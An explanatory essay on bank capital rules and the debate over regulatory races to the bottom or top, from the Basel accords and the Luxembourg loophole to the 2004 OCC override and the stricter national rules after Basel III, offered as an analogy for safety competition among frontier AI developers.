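# Competition between bank regulators after the 2008 crisis as an analogy for AI governance

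## Bank capital and the two kinds of regulatory race

Governments require banks to raise part of their funding, called capital, from their owners, because owners' money absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors, agrees a minimum for international banks, and each country sets its own requirement on top of it. Economists who modelled this arrangement expected governments to undercut one another, because a lenient government could win business for its own banks. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many countries instead raised their requirements, some of them well above the agreed minimum. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, described the earlier literature as unanimous in its prediction and the new rules as inconsistent with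 it. Some writers on AI have since taken the episode as evidence that competition need not weaken safety standards. Whether it supports their view depends on why countries raised their requirements, since they can do so for reasons unrelated to competition.

The AI side of the comparison concerns frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general AI models. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and a developer that holds a model back for safety work risks losing them to one that does not.

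### Why banks want less capital than society does

A bank might have assets of 1,000, mostly loans and bonds, with 950 of the funding from depositors and other creditors and 50 from its owners. If some borrowers default and the assets shrink to 970, the owners' stake falls to 20 and the creditors lose nothing. If the assets shrink to 930, the owners lose everything and the creditors lose 20. The owners' 50 is the bank's capital, and the bank lends it out along with the rest. A higher capital requirement therefore changes who funds the loans and doesn't make the bank hold more idle cash, although people often talk about capital as if it were money kept in a vault.

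Because limited liability means the owners can lose only what they put in, they may favour a gamble that loses money on average. Suppose the bank can take a gamble that gains 100 or loses 150 with equal odds. On average the gamble loses 25. But the owners gain 100 if it succeeds and lose only the 50 they put in if it fails, so for them it is worth 25 on average, while the creditors lose 50 on average. Had the owners put in 150, they would bear the whole loss and turn the gamble down. In *How does macroprudential regulation change bank credit supply?*, Kashyap, Tsomocos and Vardoulakis (2014) found the same incentive for excessive lending and risk-taking in a formal model. They also found an opposing incentive, because a bank that fears a run by its depositors has reason to be careful.

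Deposit insurance weakens that second force. Nearly every developed country guarantees deposits, because people who are sure of their money do not rush to withdraw it, but they also stop caring how their bank behaves. In Haufler and Maier's model, insured depositors accept the same return from a sound bank and a shaky one, while shareholders may demand extra for the risk they bear. Debt is therefore cheap for the bank, and taxpayers carry part of the expected cost of its failure. Admati, Pfleiderer and Seru (2026), Stanford finance professors who wrote to the US Federal Reserve to oppose looser rules, attribute most of banks' dislike of equity to such guarantees and subsidies.

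The damage also spreads beyond the bank's creditors. Banks lend to one another and hold similar assets, so one failure can weaken other banks and cut off credit to firms that never dealt with the failed bank. The failed bank's owners don't pay for this wider damage. Admati and colleagues point to 2007 to 2009, when a fall in American house prices, which they considered a small shock, caused havoc in a fragile system.

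Some economists dispute that banks borrow too much. DeAngelo and Stulz (2013), in *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*, argue that people will pay extra for a claim they can readily turn into money, and that producing such claims by issuing debt is a large part of what banks are for. In their model, heavy borrowing is therefore optimal, and limits on it handicap banks against lenders outside bank regulation. The model deliberately leaves out deposit insurance and conflicts of interest, so it does not address the argument from subsidies. It does explain why some bank debt is worth having and why a tighter rule may push business elsewhere. How much capital is enough remains in dispute. Admati and colleagues think society could have far more bank capital at little or no cost, while the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) treats more expensive credit as a real cost of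 capital, to be weighed against the benefit of rarer and milder crises.

### Two ratios

Regulators state their requirements as ratios, and the choice of ratio matters. The CET1 ratio divides common equity, the strictest kind of capital, by risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's assets, each multiplied by a percentage meant to reflect its risk. The leverage ratio divides capital by total exposures, without adjusting for risk.

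Suppose half of the bank's 1,000 in assets is in government bonds with a risk weight of zero and half is in business loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are then 500. If the bank finds grounds for moving 200 of the loans into a category with a weight of 50%, its risk-weighted assets fall to 400, even though the loans haven't changed.

| | Before | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
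| Total assets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 500 | 400 |
| Equity | 50 | 50 |
| CET1 ratio | 10% | 12.5% |
| Leverage ratio | 5% | 5% |

The bank looks safer by the first measure without having raised any capital. It could even replace 10 of its equity with debt and still have a CET1 ratio of 10%, though its leverage ratio would fall to 4%. When all the capital is common equity, as here, the CET1 ratio is the leverage ratio divided by the average risk weight (5% divided by 0.5, then by 0.4), so lowering the average weight raises the CET1 ratio.

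Something similar has happened on a large scale in Britain, though not mainly through relabelling. The Bank of England reports that the average risk weight at the major UK banks has fallen by 7½ percentage points since the start of 2016. As a result, a requirement to hold Tier 1 capital (a slightly broader category than common equity) equal to 14% of risk-weighted assets now amounts to about £60 billion less than it otherwise would. Much of the fall came from banks moving into assets with low risk weights, such as government debt and loans with securities as collateral. The Bank of England thinks it is good that requirements fall with risk, but accepts that banks may have been arranging their assets to suit the rules. In either case, required capital can shrink relative to the size of the banks for a decade while the headline requirement stays the same, so anyone who looks for a race to the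 bottom only in headline requirements would miss it.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. British and euro-area requirements have higher published ratios than American ones, but US regulators tend to apply heavier risk weights, so each percentage point in the US represents more capital. After adjusting for some of these differences, the Bank of England estimates that British requirements are lower than American ones.

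The leverage ratio is harder to inflate by relabelling assets, but it doesn't reflect how risky those assets are. In the speech *Just get it done*, Esho (2025), the Basel Committee's secretary general, notes that two banks with equal leverage ratios can carry vastly different risks. A bank that faced only this rule could swap its government bonds for speculative loans without needing more capital. The Committee's current standards therefore use both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio.

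Banks have more capital than they did, relative to both their risk-weighted assets and their total assets. *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (Hernández de Cos, 2026) reports that the CET1 ratio of a sample of international banks rose from less than 10% in 2011 to 14.3%, and that their equity rose from 3.5% to 6.1% of total assets. Falling risk weights could have produced the first increase but not the second, so there is a real rise in capital to explain.

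### The two races

In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their standards because any that kept higher standards than the others would lose business. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001) models this race between bank regulators who care about both stability and their own banks' profits. In the model, regulators who each set policy alone end up with lower standards than a single central regulator would choose, and the harm grows as countries' financial systems become more integrated.

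In a race to the top, by contrast, competitors raise a standard because each gains by being at least as strict as the others. A rise with any other cause does not count. Such a race can raise standards too far. Haufler and Maier quote the European Commission, which in 2011 cited a possible race to the top, with uncertain costs for growth, as a reason to hold all EU members to the same capital rules. In Haufler and Maier's own model, competing governments can push requirements higher than would be best for the countries jointly.

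The vocabulary of regulatory races comes from an American argument about company law. A US company may register in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, observed that 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had registered in Delaware, which drew roughly a quarter of its revenue from registering companies. Cary argued that because managers choose where to register, Delaware had a strong incentive to write laws that favored managers over shareholders, and to match any state that offered managers more. He wanted federal minimum standards to stop this.

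*Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein 2000) pairs this argument with Ralph Winter's 1977 reply. Winter argued that investors who dislike a state's law will pay less for shares of companies registered there. Those companies then pay more for capital and earn less, until their shares are cheap enough for someone to buy control and register the company elsewhere. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose a state whose law investors like.

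People usually remember the exchange as "race to the bottom" against "race to the top", but Winter's article did not use the second phrase, as Ahdieh (2009) points out in *Trapped in a Metaphor*. Winter adopted it in 1982, but by 1989 would defend only a "leisurely walk" to the top. Ahdieh's broader objection is that the metaphor treats two competitions as one. States compete for registrations by pleasing managers, while managers compete for capital by pleasing investors, and on Ahdieh's account only the second helps protect shareholders. Loewenstein doubts that there was much of a race, because states other than Delaware gain little from registrations and their legislators mostly write company law for other reasons.

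Winter's argument applies only partly to banks. It works because the people whom bad law would hurt also set the share price. Bank shareholders and uninsured creditors do price the risk of failure, at least when they do not expect a rescue. Insured depositors have no reason to price that risk, and taxpayers play no part in setting prices.

Financial officials still worry about a race to the bottom. Esho and Hernández de Cos both warn that one could follow if common international standards gave way. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), drawing lessons for digital regulation from the post-2008 reforms, fears a race in which one jurisdiction suffers the harm while another gets the profits.

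### Who competes, and what else can raise a standard

Ahdieh's distinction between states and managers has a counterpart in banking, where competition occurs at three levels. Countries compete to host banks and to help their own banks win business abroad. Agencies within a country can also compete. An American bank can choose a federal or state charter, which helps determine who supervises it, much as a company's choice to incorporate in Delaware determines which law applies. Banks compete with one another and with lenders outside bank regulation. A finding about one level may not hold at another, because governments answer to taxpayers and voters as well as to banks, while a firm deciding how much to spend on safety answers to neither taxpayers nor voters. The distinction matters for AI because arguments about competition sometimes concern governments and sometimes developers.

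At any of these levels a standard can rise for four different reasons, of which competition is one.

The simplest explanation is a shared shock. After a crisis, many governments see at once what a bank failure costs, and each tightens its rules to protect itself, whatever its neighbours do. Haufler and Maier mention Ireland and Iceland, where rescuing the banks threatened the public finances as a whole, and they note that many of the countries that went beyond the international minimum have large banking sectors relative to their economies. We would expect this if governments were protecting their own taxpayers. If fear is the cause, standards should also slip as memory of the crisis fades. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described such a cycle in remarks reported in American Banker's *Fed's Barr*: people grow complacent, regulation weakens, and a "sugar high" follows before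 the costs appear.

Governments may also tighten their rules by agreement, each accepting a stricter rule on the understanding that the others will too. Such an agreement is a remedy for a race to the bottom, and its success is little evidence of what competition would have done without it. The Basel Committee has no legal power to enforce its standards, but Esho explains that it can publish where a country departs from them and leave market participants to judge. An agreement like this can explain why countries raised their rules to the common minimum, but it less easily explains why some went further. Because the post-crisis agreement came within about two years of the crisis, timing does little to separate the effects of the two, so the countries that went further than they had agreed to are more informative.

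Competition is the third cause, and the only one that produces a true race to the top. To show that competition caused the tightening, one would want evidence that stricter rules gave a country's banks some advantage, such as customers or cheaper funding, and that other governments tightened their rules in response. Evidence that banks in a strict country do well is not enough, since they may be doing well for other reasons.

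The last cause is pressure from investors or foreign markets. Major British banks hold common equity worth about 2% of risk-weighted assets beyond what regulators require. The Bank of England's reasons for this include the expectations of investors and rating agencies, the requirements of overseas regulators, and the banks' own wish to stay clear of their regulatory buffers. Such pressure can start a race if investors compare banks and charge the weaker ones more, because each bank that adds capital then makes its rivals look worse and gives them a reason to follow. There is no race if each bank would hold the same extra capital without rivals. The amount of extra capital is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence that banks, or the governments that regulate them, respond to one another.

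## Competition and agreement before the crisis, 1974 to 2008

On 26 June 1974 German supervisors closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small bank in Cologne that had lost heavily by speculating on exchange rates. Other banks had already paid Herstatt German marks that day but did not receive the dollars they were due in New York, where it was still morning. The failure disrupted currency trading well beyond Germany. Franklin National, an American bank, collapsed the same year. Amrein (2024), in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, treats the two failures as the trigger for an international rethink of bank supervision. By the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, had set up what is now the Basel Committee.

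The Basel Committee's first chairman, George Blunden, said its main objective was to help ensure that banks were solvent and had enough cash. But the Committee took until 1987 to agree on a capital requirement. The governors had also considered an early warning system for crises, but according to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*, this shrank to an informal sharing of gossip. The Committee's first product was the Concordat of 1975, which divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between its home country and the host country. One aim was that no bank should escape supervision, according to *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), where the Committee has its headquarters.

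### The Luxembourg loophole

German banks were escaping much of German banking regulation through Luxembourg. *A Lost Game of Bank Bargains* (Kemmerer 2023) uses government and bank archives to reconstruct how they did this. German law limited a bank's lending to 18 times its own funds, but the limit applied only to the parent bank. A parent could put some of its capital into a Luxembourg subsidiary, which could then lend against the same money a second time. In 1976 and 1977, Deutsche Bank's Luxembourg subsidiary had loans worth 40 times its capital. Luxembourg also offered lower taxes and had abolished minimum reserves, the deposits that banks must keep at the central bank.

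The obvious remedy was consolidation, which means applying the limit to the parent and its subsidiaries as one group. German private banks opposed it, largely because they feared losing business to foreign rivals, and German officials became wary of burdening them. Luxembourg also had reason to resist because it relied on the banks for tax revenue. France and Britain pressed Luxembourg to regulate more, but Kemmerer finds that they mainly worried about losing business from Paris and London. Their pressure on Luxembourg is not an example of regulators competing by tightening their own rules.

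Germany made do with a series of voluntary agreements until November 1983, when the Hamburg bank Schröder, Münchmeyer, Hengst & Co. nearly collapsed. With equity of 110 million marks, it had used its Luxembourg subsidiary to help lend 900 million to one construction equipment group. German law would have allowed it to lend that group only 75% of its capital. The following year Germany finalised a law requiring consolidation. The near-collapse hastened the change, but the Basel Committee and the European Community had both issued guidance on the subject a few months earlier, so it is hard to say how much either the shock or international agreement contributed. Competition had clearly worked in the other direction. (Kemmerer thinks the informal German system served the country well on the whole, and Germany did have fewer banking troubles than most industrialised economies in those years.)

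### How Basel I came about

The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 turned the Committee's attention to capital. Oatley reports in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, none of which could now service its loans. The International Monetary Fund needed more money to lend to the debtors, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay, but wanted the banks to hold more capital in return.

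American banks objected that this would hurt them against foreign banks, especially Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital. To see why, suppose creditors charge 8% and shareholders want 15%, whatever the bank's mix of funding. A $1,000 loan then costs $82.10 a year to fund with $30 of equity and $84.20 with $60. The difference is only a fifth of a percentage point, but large companies can shop around for a loan, so it may decide which bank gets the business. By Amrein's account, Japanese banks controlled about an eighth of American banking assets. Congress therefore tied higher requirements at home to an international agreement.

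In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed a leverage ratio of 5% to the other central bank governors, who rejected it. The Committee went on comparing national definitions of capital without settling on one. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced that they had agreed on a definition and on a system of risk weights that also covered off-balance-sheet commitments. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) stated that the aim was to bring supervisory policies closer together among countries with major banking centres. The Bank's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) presented the deal as a response to demands from international banks.

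New York and London were the two most important financial centres. If their regulators adopted a common standard, a foreign bank that fell short of it could expect trouble doing business in either city. The two governments did not need to make the threat openly. Japan joined the arrangement later in 1987, and the Basel Committee, faced with a deal between three of its most powerful members, reached its own agreement that December. The central bank governors approved the accord, now called Basel I, in July 1988, and banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

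This episode has two main interpretations. Ethan Kapstein, a political scientist whose account became the starting point for many later histories, saw the accord as a solution to a shared problem. Governments wanted safer banks, but each also wanted its own banks to be competitive and deregulated to help them, which undermined efforts to cooperate. A common understanding of the risks, together with leadership by the United States and Britain, allowed them to overcome this problem. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters without putting American banks at a disadvantage, and did so by shifting income from Japanese banks to American ones. In their view, the accord offered no joint gains, and the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its market power to rule out the status quo.

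The sequence of events supports Oatley and Nabors's account of how the agreement came about. Volcker's attempt at persuasion failed in 1984, and the Committee moved quickly only once two members had acted without it. Their claim that Japan and the others gained nothing is less clearly right. International banks lend heavily to one another, so a Japanese bank benefits if its American counterparties are less likely to fail, even if it would rather not pay for the improvement. American pressure also does not easily explain what happened afterwards, when regulators wanted others to see them enforcing the accord. Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically for its adoption.

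Both interpretations hold that fear of foreign competition made it harder for a country to raise capital requirements alone. It was still possible, since American regulators had introduced capital requirements earlier in the 1980s, before any international agreement, in response to bank failures at home and the debt crisis.

### The 8% rule and the ways round it

Basel I required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets. At least half had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves, and the rest could include items such as hidden reserves and subordinated debt (debt that a failed bank repays only after its other debts). The 8% minimum was a compromise. Amrein reports that proposals in 1985 and 1987 had aimed at 10% and 9%, and that the Committee's calculations showed French and Japanese banks falling short of the levels under discussion. American and British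 banks could meet them only by counting subordinated debt. Most banks already had ratios between 7% and 10%, so the accord did more to stop a long decline in capital ratios than to force a large increase.

It also focused regulators' attention on one tool. *From Basel to bailouts (2015)* points out that most European countries had previously relied on many others, including limits on who could open a bank, liquidity rules and restrictions on lending and investment.

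The risk weights determined how much capital each asset needed. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, works out the amounts for $1,000 of each:

| Asset worth $1,000 | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a business | 100% | $80 |
| Residential mortgage | 50% | $40 |
| Highly rated mortgage-backed security | 20% | $16 |
| US government bond | 0% | $0 |

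The weight for mortgage-backed securities came later than the others, when regulators began to use credit ratings to set capital requirements.

Such broad categories gave banks two ways to take more risk on the same capital. The simpler way was to pick the riskiest assets within a category. A loan to a heavily indebted start-up needed $80 of capital per $1,000, the same as a loan to the safest corporation, but paid more interest. The other way was securitisation, in which a bank pools loans and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. With $40 of capital, a bank could hold either $1,000 of mortgages or $2,500 of highly rated securities backed by similar mortgages. A bank could also move loans into a separate vehicle funded by short-term debt and guarantee that debt. This required much less capital than keeping the loans on its own books.

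Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities serving this purpose amounted to more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks, and close to half at some of them. Good loans were the easiest to sell, so the loans a bank kept were on average worse than before, even though its capital ratio stayed at 8% or more.

These evasions were the main reason for Basel II, which the Committee proposed in 1999 and published in June 2004. Basing weights on the actual risk of each loan was meant to remove the incentive for arbitrage that crude weights had created. Large banks already estimated default risk loan by loan, and regulators could not easily match their data. The Committee had also already let banks use internal models for trading risks in 1996. Under Basel II, a large bank could, with its supervisor's approval, estimate the inputs to the formula that set its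 capital requirement. Other banks used standard weights, many based on credit ratings.

The weakness was that a bank that estimated lower risks needed less capital, and supervisors had to judge whether the estimates were honest and competent. Romano finds that banks' models generally gave lower requirements than the standard weights. BIS reports that the Committee later found a worrying degree of variation in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets, and that many people stopped believing banks' capital ratios at the height of the crisis.

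Commercial rivalry also affected the negotiations. According to Oatley, German officials delayed the proposals to protect German banks' advantages under the first accord, and European governments worried that internal models would favour American banks, which were more used to them. Lall (2014) describes intense battles between large international banks and smaller lenders over who would gain. But Basel II came too late to explain the build-up of risk before 2007. European banks were only beginning to apply it, and American banks still used a version of Basel I.

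### London's light touch and the American choice of regulator

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, was among the first banks to benefit from the new accord. In June 2007 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank supervisor, approved its use of internal models. The bank judged that it had capital to spare and announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and depositors queued to withdraw their money. The immediate cause was a lack of funding, but a supervisor watching the bank closely would probably not have let it pay out more capital that summer.

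People in London called this style of supervision "light touch", and competition was part of the official case for it. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 required the authority to consider the desirability of keeping Britain competitive. In 2009 Adair Turner, its chairman since September 2008, told members of Parliament that politicians had pressed it to be less intrusive before the crisis. Still, there is no London without foreign rivals to compare against, and there are other explanations. British supervision had been informal for decades. Amrein describes how the Bank of England supervised banks without a legal mandate until 1979, and how the European Community scaled back its first plans for banking legislation after Britain, which disliked detailed rules, had joined. In *After the fall*, Cioffi puts more weight on the ideological belief, held on both sides of the Atlantic, that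 markets could largely regulate themselves.

In the United States the competition was easier to observe, because a lender could change regulator without moving. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised federally chartered savings institutions. Both agencies were funded by fees from the firms they supervised, so they lost income when a large firm left. Cioffi describes a race to the bottom between regulators, citing the insurer AIG and the large mortgage lender Countrywide, which both arranged to come under the OTS because of its reputation for laxity. Both firms got into severe trouble in the crisis, and Congress abolished the OTS in 2010.

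Two prominent cases do not establish a pattern, and the broader evidence is mixed. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) reviews research on the subject. One study found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did, so a bank seeking leniency would be expected to leave the federal system. Two others found that most changes of regulator between 1970 and 2012 resulted from new banking policies or mergers, and that the banks involved were usually small. But JP Morgan and HSBC moved from state to national supervision in 2004, when the OCC freed national banks from many state lending laws. The timing suggests that the change may have attracted them, though large banks with branches in many states had other reasons to want a single regulator.

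### What the 2004 override did to lenders

The OCC's decision also allowed Di Maggio and colleagues to study competition between lenders, for which the evidence is much better than for competition between regulators. From 1999, some states had passed laws against predatory lending. These laws typically required lenders to consider whether a borrower could repay, and restricted prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a mortgage early). On 7 January 2004 the OCC declared that such laws no longer applied to national banks. State banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey them.

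Di Maggio and colleagues used nearly seven million mortgages from 2002 to 2005, about half of them in states with predatory-lending laws. They measured how national banks' lending changed after the override of those laws and subtracted the change among other lenders in the same county and month. Both groups faced the same local economy, so a general rise in demand for mortgages should cancel out. As a further check, they subtracted the corresponding difference in states without such laws, where the override should have had no effect.

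National banks responded strongly. In the first comparison, the share of their loans with prepayment penalties rose by about 15 percentage points relative to other lenders (the average across all loans was about 30%), and their borrowers' credit scores fell by about 41 points. In the stricter comparison, the effects were smaller and credit scores fell by only about 10 points, but the increase in prepayment penalties remained. The national banks were simply using a new freedom, so this was not yet a race.

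The override gave the other lenders no new freedom. But in counties where national banks had a large share of the market, they made more of the risky loans that state law still allowed, rather than leaving the riskiest borrowers to the national banks. The share of their loans with adjustable rates rose by 6 percentage points, as did the share with deferred repayment, on which the debt can grow over time or a large sum falls due at the end. The share of interest-only loans rose by 5 points. Di Maggio and colleagues found broadly no such change where national banks had little of the market. The other lenders also did not increase their use of prepayment penalties, which the state laws restricted. The complex mortgages they made after the override were about 5% more likely to default in the counties where national banks had a large share.

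This closely fits the definition of a race to the bottom, and at least one lender anticipated it. New Century, a large subprime lender (one that lent to people with poor credit), warned investors in a filing for 2004 that national banks, which were exempt from the state laws, might take market share from it.

Di Maggio and colleagues acknowledge that national banks did not choose their counties at random. The banks had larger shares in less populated places, for example. To account for this, the researchers matched counties with similar incomes, education and credit scores, and compared areas where house prices later moved alike, with much the same results. Lending in states with and without the laws had also followed parallel paths before 2004. A more important limitation is that the direct effect on national banks accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in the loan features studied.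 The study is good evidence that competition can lower lending standards, but much weaker evidence that it caused the housing bubble.

### Rating agencies

Most of these mortgages ended up in securities, and investors relied on credit ratings to judge which were safe. The main agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, had charged investors for their ratings until around 1970. By the 2000s the bank that put a security together chose the agency and paid for the rating. It could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that gave the most favourable answer, and investors usually did not learn of the others. An agency that insisted on more protection against losses risked losing the fee to a rival that required less. Companies that AI developers pay to test their models may face a similar temptation to lower their standards.

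The agencies also helped design mortgage securities. A typical deal divided the payments from a pool of mortgages into layers, with the lowest layer taking the first losses and the top layer the last. If the pool contained $100 million of loans and an agency's model required the top layer to be protected against losses of 20%, the bank could sell $80 million with the highest rating, AAA. If the requirement was 15%, it could sell $85 million as AAA, and so pay the lower interest rate that investors accept on AAA securities on another $5 million. Banks knew roughly how the models worked, and agency analysts told them what would earn the rating they wanted, so both sides adjusted the deal until it passed.

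The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure alone doesn't show whether the analysts were compromised or just wrong. Corporate bonds provide better evidence on competition. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that, as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Corporate bonds are simpler than mortgage securities and have many more issuers, so each issuer had less power over the agency. The pressure was presumably greater in mortgages, but the study did not test that.

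A high rating also reduced the capital a bank needed, as the $16 in the table shows, and ratings affected which loans lenders would make. Moody's considered possible breaches of predatory-lending laws when it rated a security. Di Maggio and colleagues found that national banks became 5% more likely to securitise their loans after the override.

### Was it competition or misjudged risk?

A simpler explanation for the weak rules is that regulators, bankers and rating agencies all thought mortgages were safer than they were. Romano provides much of the evidence for this. The Committee's decision to give mortgages half the weight of business loans suited governments that wanted to encourage home ownership, but it was also reasonable, because borrowers in the 1980s generally had good credit. Subprime loans performed as expected from 1998 to 2006 because rising house prices let borrowers refinance.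 When defaults began to rise, the Federal Reserve thought the subprime market was too small to threaten the economy.

Undercutting between countries is also a poor explanation for the 50% risk weight on mortgages, because every country used the same weight and so none gained an advantage from it. In Romano's view, the agreement itself did the damage by encouraging banks across the world to buy the same securities, which turned what might have been a largely American problem into a global one. In January 2007, non-American institutions sponsored close to half of the $1.2 trillion of vehicles that were funding such assets with short-term debt. Romano concedes that banks might have crowded into similar assets anyway, since managers are blamed less when they fail along with everyone else.

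Misjudgement does not explain everything. Romano also describes how the agreed definition of capital included weak items that mattered to the banks of influential countries, such as deferred tax assets for Japan and mortgage servicing rights for the United States. These look more like favours to those countries' banks than errors about risk. Optimism about house prices also cannot easily explain Di Maggio and colleagues' results. If lenders had loosened their terms only because they expected prices to keep rising, those still bound by state law should have loosened theirs whether or not national banks were strong in their county.

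Some of the evidence suggests a cause other than competition or ignorance. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, later recalled that regulators had known credit quality was deteriorating but hesitated to restrict subprime loans because they saw the loans as a way for poorer and minority families to buy homes. Politicians of both parties supported that goal.

Misjudged risk seems to explain the capital rules better than competition does, though competition seems to explain part of what lenders did under those rules. The two could reinforce each other, because a lender that expects house prices to rise sees little danger in matching a rival's terms.

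Romano prefers to let countries' regulations differ more, so that one mistake does not reach every bank, and to rely more on rules such as a simple leverage ratio, which do not steer banks towards particular assets. American commercial banks had faced a leverage ratio since the 1980s, but that alone did not keep Citigroup from needing a government rescue in 2008.

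## Countries that went beyond Basel III, 2009 to 2017

In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, met in Washington and agreed to reform financial regulation together. The following April they set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to coordinate the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The Basel Committee proposed new capital rules in December 2009, settled the main numbers in September 2010 and finished the text, known as Basel III, that December. Basel II had taken five years, and Howarth and Quaglia, in *The Comparative Political Economy of Basel III in Europe*, attribute the faster pace to the political attention the crisis had brought to the subject.

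### What Basel III required

Under Basel II a bank needed common equity worth only 2% of its risk-weighted assets, because other kinds of capital could make up the rest of the required 8%. According to the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), the new minimum was 4.5%, plus a 2.5% "conservation buffer", for a total of 7%. The Committee also narrowed the definition of common equity, so the real increase was larger. Total required capital rose much less, from 8% to 10.5%. A bank with assets of 1,000 and risk-weighted assets of 500 had needed 10 of common equity and now needed 35.

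A bank that falls into the buffer can keep operating, but the further it falls, the more it must restrict dividends and bonuses. During the crisis, some banks kept paying them as their capital ran down, which the Committee described as a collective action problem. A bank that cuts its dividend alone may look weaker than its rivals, and a rule that binds every bank removes that worry. Countries could also raise the capital requirement by up to 2.5 percentage points during a credit boom.

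The Committee planned a leverage ratio of 3% as a backstop, which it would test until 2017. For the bank with assets of 1,000, that means capital of about 30. Two liquidity rules addressed the kind of funding weakness that had brought down Northern Rock. One, due in 2015, required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The other, due in 2018, limited how far a bank could fund long-term lending with short-term borrowing.

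In November 2011 regulators published a list of almost 30 large banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system, called global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. From January 2016 these banks had to start building up extra common equity of 1% to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. According to Mondaq, national authorities could require more. Most of the Basel III package was to be in force by 2019.

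In 2012 the Committee began to review members' rules and publish the results. Walter (2014) reports in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* that assessors were instructed to disregard any rule stricter than the minimum, and that a country could not use strictness in one area to make up for laxity in another. The reviews therefore put pressure on countries that fell short of the minimum but gave no credit for exceeding it, so the agreement does little to explain why some countries went further.

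### Four stricter regimes

Switzerland, whose government had rescued UBS in 2008, was the first to go further. In October 2010, weeks after the Basel numbers came out, a commission of regulators, bankers and other experts proposed that UBS and Credit Suisse hold common equity of 10% and a further 9% that could consist of contingent convertible bonds (CoCos), debt that turns into shares if the bank's capital ratio falls below a set level. Swissinfo's headline, *Swiss banks get stricter rules than Basel III*, was accurate, but the gap in common equity soon narrowed because the new G-SIB surcharge raised Basel III's own requirement for such banks to between 8% and 9.5%. Rochet (2014), in *The Extra Cost of Swiss Banking Regulation*, therefore puts the extra common equity required by Switzerland at only 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Most of the remaining Swiss addition consisted of CoCos.

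On 25 November 2011, Sweden's finance ministry, central bank (the Riksbank) and supervisor (Finansinspektionen) jointly announced a plan for higher capital requirements (Mondo Visione, *New Capital Requirements For Swedish Banks*, 2011). The four major banks, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank, would need common equity of 10% from 2013 and 12% from 2015. The authorities said the banks were already close to these levels.

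Britain's government-appointed Independent Commission on Banking recommended in September 2011 that large banks put everyday deposits, payments and small-business lending into separate subsidiaries with their own capital. The largest of these "ring-fenced" banks would need 10% in common equity, and 17% including loss-absorbing debt. *Different preferences create divided implementation of Basel III* reports that the commission wanted capital rules for investment banking to follow the international standard, so that British firms would not be at a disadvantage. The commission was strictest about the business that foreign rivals were least likely to take. The government accepted the 10% requirement but rejected the commission's proposed leverage ratio of 4.06%.

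American regulators concentrated on leverage. In April 2014 they finalised leverage requirements of 5% for the eight largest bank holding companies and 6% for their insured bank subsidiaries. They also proposed a tighter version of the 30-day liquidity rule, with a schedule two years ahead of Basel's. In 2015 the Federal Reserve set its own G-SIB surcharges, which it estimated at 1% to 4.5% for the eight companies.

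| Banks covered | Measure | Basel III | National rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS and Credit Suisse | CET1 ratio | 8–9.5% | 10% |
| UBS and Credit Suisse | Total capital ratio | 11.5–13% | up to 19% |
| Four major Swedish banks | CET1 ratio | 7% (at least 8% for Nordea, a G-SIB) | 12% |
| Largest British ring-fenced banks | CET1 ratio | 7% | 10% |
| Eight largest US banks | Leverage ratio | 3% | 5% (6% for insured subsidiaries) |
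| Eight largest US banks | G-SIB surcharge | 1–2.5% | 1–4.5% |

(The figures leave out the buffer for credit booms.)

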